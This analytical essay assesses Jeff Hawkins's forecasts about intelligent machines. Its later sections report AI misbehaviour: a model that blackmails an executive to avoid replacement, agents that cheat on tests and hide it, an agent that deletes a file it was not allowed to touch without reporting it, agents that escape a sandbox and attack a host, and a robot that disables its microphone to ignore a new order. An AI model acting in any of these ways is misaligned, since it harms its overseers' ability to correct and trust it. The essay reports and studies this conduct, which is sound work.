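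Actual models are much slower than either figure. In November 2024 the chipmaker Cerebras ran a language model with 405 billion parameters at 969 tokens a second, which was exceptionally fast for a model of that size. That is about 730 words a second, or about 290 times the pace of ordinary speech. The model would have to run more than 3,000 times faster to reach a million times that pace. The gap is so large because Hawkins compared a transistor with a neuron, but a thought takes a great many transistors. This model does about 800 billion arithmetic operations for every token.

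Hawkins also predicted that machines would get through years of study "in mere minutes", and this has partly come true. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) reports that researchers used thousands of AI agents to analyse data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. Even at human speed, two thousand agents would do more than a thousand hours of work in that time. The speed came mostly from having many copies, which Hawkins listed as a separate advantage.

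Hawkins was right about capacity. The agents in the physics test did almost as well without web access, even on a problem whose notation makes no sense to anyone who hasn't read a particular paper. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the literature and that their breadth of knowledge exceeds any individual's. Hawkins thought a memory could usefully be much larger than the brain, and so far networks have kept improving as they get larger.

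His forecast about copying is the best of the four. He wrote that once engineers had trained a machine they could duplicate it endlessly, and that people would swap and sell trained memories. He imagined changing what a machine knew by loading new connections into it, as if one could turn an English speaker into a French speaker. This is very close to what happens with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 are both open-weight, but the physics scores show that such models are not yet the best.

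Users can change a copy of a model by training a small set of added numbers, a method called low-rank adaptation. One layer of a network might hold a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million in all. The user leaves W unchanged and trains two thin grids, B with 8 columns and A with 8 rows. The layer then uses W + BA. B and A contain only 65,536 numbers in total, so they make a small file that people can share, and replacing that file gives the same model a different speciality.

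Hawkins predicted that one team's visual system could be joined to another team's hearing without retraining both from the bottom up. In 2023, Salesforce researchers did nearly this with sight and language. They took an image model and a language model that were already trained, left both unchanged, and trained a small network to connect them.

Machines now learn from laser pulses, protein sequences and gene activity, as Hawkins predicted. He also suspected that the revolutionary uses would come from these exotic senses, but the biggest revolution so far has come from text that people wrote for each other.

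### Robots and conversation

Humanoid robots have improved a good deal since Hawkins called the best robots of his day "lumbering zombies". The company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent eleven months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts. A month earlier, the company 1X had begun taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household humanoid. 1X planned to have a human operator guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned.

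Robots can load parts and do chores under supervision, but androids like C-3PO are still fictional after twenty-two years, as Hawkins predicted when he said they would stay so for "a very long time". His comparison also holds for the complete robot of fiction, since a machine has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before any machine could be left to run a house. But machines could walk and talk well before they helped with major proofs. Boston Dynamics had a humanoid doing backflips in 2017, and chatbots could talk fluently by 2022.

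His conclusion has held up better than his reasons for it. He argued that motors and batteries improve slowly, and that a robot butler would cost more than a human one. But Neo's price is less than a year's pay for a full-time assistant in the United States. These robots lack competence, and Hawkins had expected intelligence to be the part that improved quickly.

Hawkins was wrong about conversation. He and Blakeslee write that intelligent machines will not "even interact with us in humanlike ways", and that passing the Turing test would require a humanlike life and most of a real human's experiences and emotions. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the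 time. A five-minute conversation doesn't meet Hawkins's standard of "all matters", but the model did this without having lived a life, by learning from what people wrote about theirs.

Hawkins also thought giving a machine a humanlike mind would be "quite pointless", but many people want at least the appearance of one. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, whose chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, have drawn millions of users.

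This forecast gets a clear fail for outcome and "untested" for route, since nobody has built a cortex-based machine that can hold a conversation. Hawkins could still say that today's chatbots only sound like us, with nothing humanlike behind the words. That would defend his view of machine minds but not his forecast, which was about how the machines would interact with people.

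## Was the book right that intelligent machines would not threaten people?

Hawkins thought intelligent machines would be safe because they would lack the drives of animals, which was also why he thought they would not act like people. "We are not going to be overrun by robots," he writes in the prologue, and he gives his argument in chapter 8.

He begins with history. People once feared steam engines and electricity, and later told stories about computers that woke up and turned on their owners. Those fears now look silly. This is a weak start, because people have also feared things that really were dangerous, and Hawkins himself puts nuclear energy in that group. He judges a technology partly by how much harm one accident or misuse can do. Nuclear power comes out badly, cars and aircraft do better, and telephones do almost nothing but good. He expects intelligent machines to be more like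 telephones, for these reasons:

1. Intelligence is the cortical algorithm. Fear, paranoia and desire come from older parts of the brain, and engineers can build the first without the others.
2. Machines will therefore have no ambition or appetites, and won't resent working for us. They will have nothing like human emotion "unless we painstakingly design them to", and the best uses for them have little emotional content anyway.
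3. They will only be tools, with no special ability to destroy property or manipulate people.
4. They will not replicate themselves, since intelligence and self-replication have no logical connection.
5. The ethical questions they raise will probably be easier than those about genetics and nuclear technology.

Hawkins calls intelligent machines "tools", but he expects some to be "very powerful superhuman intelligent systems". The first two premises address only one of the fears he lists, that machines might turn on us. He also says that they won't threaten large populations or give great power to small malevolent groups. Their lack of desires isn't enough to establish this, since a nuclear bomb has no desires either and is still dangerous.

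### Goals without emotions

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book on his blog in April 2005, found the pages on risk the most disturbing part. He agreed that an AI was unlikely to have human motives, but said it could have a wide variety of other goals, many just as dangerous. He also suspected that Hawkins would have to build in some goal besides obedience to get his system to learn at all. If Hawkins was taking no more care than this, McCluskey wrote, "I hope he fails to produce intelligent software."

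Hawkins had already used a good example of McCluskey's point without noticing. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had warned of robots that escape human control, and Hawkins compared these robots to the enchanted broomsticks in The Sorcerer's Apprentice. The broomsticks flood the house because the apprentice told them to fetch water and can't make them stop, not because they have ambitions or a grudge against him.

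McCluskey was only half right about learning. A language model can learn a great deal just by predicting text, with no goal in the ordinary sense. But prediction is not enough for acting. On Hawkins's theory, the cortex moves an arm by predicting that the arm will move. Whichever movement it predicts, the prediction comes true, so accuracy alone can't determine which movement a machine should make. The machine also needs some way to rank outcomes.

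Goertzel (2004), in *On Biological and Digital Intelligence*, complained that Hawkins ignored machines that improve themselves. An AI that can rewrite its own code might keep improving until it is far smarter than people. Goertzel guessed that Hawkins missed this because he was thinking about brains, which can't see their own wiring and would probably die if they tampered with it. A digital copy of the cortex wouldn't have these limits and could gradually turn itself into something quite unlike a cortex, which might remove any safety that came from the resemblance.

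Hawkins responded to the idea in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), arguing that knowledge of the world comes from observation and experiment, which take time however fast a machine thinks. This is true of biology and much of physics, but less so of software, where a computer can often test an idea in seconds. A self-improving machine would need to be good at software.

### The map and the judge

Hawkins still believes that intelligent machines would not threaten people. In Recode Decode's *Donna Dubinsky and Jeff Hawkins, co-founders, Numenta* (2016), he and Dubinsky argued that nobody should fear a machine takeover, and he told Jiemian News much the same after ChatGPT appeared. His fullest defence is in *A Thousand Brains*, where he compares the neocortex to a map, which people can use for good or harm but which has no goals of its own. He made the same distinction in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode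 *Jeff Hawkins*, where he defined intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world and said that other parts of the brain are very much involved in emotion and in how people treat each other.

The second book also discusses goal misalignment, the danger that a machine will pursue a harmful goal and nobody will be able to stop it. Hawkins says this would require two improbable things. The machine would have to accept our first request and then ignore all later ones, and he asks why anyone would design a machine to do that. It would also have to seize enough of the world's resources to defeat every attempt to stop it. He says people should never give one machine that much control, just as they require several people to launch a nuclear missile. He also expects designers to add safety features, like the system in his car that brakes before a collision.

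Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, is especially well placed to criticize this argument because he accepts most of Hawkins's theory of the brain. He agrees that a map has no desires, but points out that people will want machines that do more than provide a map. Hawkins himself says we would not want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun. Such robots need some motivation, and Hawkins describes how the brain supplies it. The neocortex proposes a route to food, and the older brain rejects it because there are tigers along the way.

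Byrnes turns this into a design with two parts, a planner that predicts what each plan would lead to and a judge that approves or rejects the plan. He argues that the judge can't be a second intelligent machine, because that machine would need its own motivation, so he assumes it is a fairly simple program. It must learn to approve of useful steps as well as the final goal. If the goal is a Mars colony, for example, it must also approve of an oxygen machine, the gear that machine needs, and the lubricant for the gear.

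This can go wrong in two ways. The designers may give the judge the wrong standard, for example by telling a machine that runs a company to raise the share price and nothing else. Or the judge may have the right standard but learn the wrong values for the steps along the way. Byrnes's best example of a planner at odds with its judge is Hawkins, who devotes part of his second book to how the neocortex can thwart the older brain, and thinks this is good.

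Byrnes also shows how a machine could come to ignore later requests without anyone designing it to. In an example he borrows from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot is on its way to fetch coffee when it sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. The planner predicts almost no chance of coffee if the robot hears the new order, and a 99 percent chance if it switches off its microphone. The judge still scores plans only on whether they lead to coffee, so it approves the second plan. "Fetch coffee unless I say otherwise" would be a much better goal, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to install a goal like that reliably.

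One part of his argument needs updating, because AI companies now train neural networks to act as judges, and these networks understand far more than a simple program could. They still make mistakes, and a model that trains against such a judge can learn to exploit those mistakes. Byrnes's argument about the first improbability is stronger than Hawkins's. Hawkins's point about resources is harder to answer, because a machine with a bad goal can do only as much harm as its abilities and access allow.

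### Emotions nobody designed

Hawkins's claim that machines will have nothing like human emotion unless designers work hard to build it in has held up badly for language models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write short stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, then recorded the network's internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged that activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern specific to that emotion. The pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as the painkiller dose a user reported taking increased, with the rest of the message unchanged.

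The team then strengthened these patterns artificially to see whether they affected behaviour. They asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and rated each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Strengthening "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, enough to raise the chance of the model choosing it from 50 percent to about 77 percent. Strengthening "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points.

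The patterns also affect bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the work, describes a test in which the model receives information that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. The two patterns had the same effects on how often the model cheated on programming tasks it couldn't do honestly. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

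This doesn't mean that Claude feels anything, and the patterns may work quite differently from human emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood in the network's activity. But nobody at Anthropic had to painstakingly design the patterns. The model learned them from human writing, because an angry customer writes differently from a happy one, and a model that can tell them apart predicts the text better.

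Hawkins wrote that a machine could understand human emotions without having them. In language models the two aren't separate, because the patterns that help a model predict what a desperate character will do also influence its own behavior. A cortex-based machine might have the same problem if, as he believed, the cortex uses prediction both to understand the world and to act in it.

### Cheating without malice

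Current AI agents often cheat, the kind of failure McCluskey and Byrnes had in mind. They find ways to get a good score without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

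| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures are rough. The true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order near the top means little. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Still, the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too big to be noise, and it is encouraging because it suggests that developers can train most of this behaviour away.

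Telling a model not to cheat helps less than Hawkins might have expected. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent with no warning to 8.5 percent with the sternest warning, but four models cheated more after a warning. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes mention an instruction in their written reasoning and then break it. The models were given the task and the prohibition together, so this isn't quite the case Hawkins called improbable, but they did pursue one request at the expense of another without anyone designing them to.

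Cheating also spreads between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among those who saw a teammate get away with it, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still did it. Hawkins liked the idea of joining many intelligent machines in "a grand hierarchy", but he didn't consider that they might copy each other's bad behavior.

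Some incidents have extended beyond the tests. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. There is no sign that any of these agents were pursuing wealth or power, and the OpenAI agents were apparently trying to get a better score.

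### Copies and weapons

Hawkins's denial that machines will replicate themselves depends on thinking of them as hardware. A computer can't build another computer, but programs have copied themselves from machine to machine since at least the Morris worm of 1988. Hawkins himself wrote that intelligent machines "could replicate like software", though he meant that people would do the copying. According to the report that Jurvetson quotes, Hawkins granted in 2014 that the ability to self-replicate is dangerous. Anthropic now says its experiments suggest that small models may be able to copy themselves onto household devices such as televisions and ovens within months. Hawkins was right that intelligence and self-replication are different, but a machine that is good at using computers can learn to copy files.

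The premise about tools has aged no better. Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. For biological weapons, the rate is 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. Getting past a safeguard is far from having a weapon, but telephones don't need to be tested for this risk at all. Hawkins's claim about manipulation is also hard to reconcile with his suggestion, a few pages later, that machines could understand people's motives and help to reduce conflict "like a supersmart diplomat", because a good diplomat knows how to influence people.

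Hawkins's comparison with nuclear technology also weakens his argument. Enrico Fermi had control rods before he started the first reactor, and Byrnes says that nobody has yet invented an equivalent for brain-like AI. Hawkins also thought legal restrictions were a long way off. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, twenty years after the book came out, which is long enough that he can't be called wrong.

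### No takeover so far

No machine has taken over, and no group has used AI to cause a disaster on the scale of a nuclear bomb. Taken literally, Hawkins's forecast that intelligent machines would not turn on humanity or threaten large populations has held for twenty-two years, so its outcome gets a provisional pass. This is weak evidence for his reasoning, because machines were too limited to take over anything for most of those years, and both he and his critics would have expected the same result. He also claimed that intelligent machines would be among the least dangerous technologies ever developed. That claim gets a poor grade because the ones we have need constant testing for dangers he ruled out.

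The route grade is "untested", since nobody has built a cortex-based machine of comparable ability. Such a machine might well be safer than a language model, because it could learn from cameras and weather instruments instead of human writing and might never pick up patterns like desperation. But it would still need something to make it act. Even on Numenta's own mailing list, Bender (2015), in *Response to Jeff Hawkins interview*, wrote that an isolated cortex "can cause nothing" and that Numenta's system would have to include some equivalent of the structures beneath it. Hawkins's theory is about the cortex, but the danger his critics describe comes mostly from these added structures.
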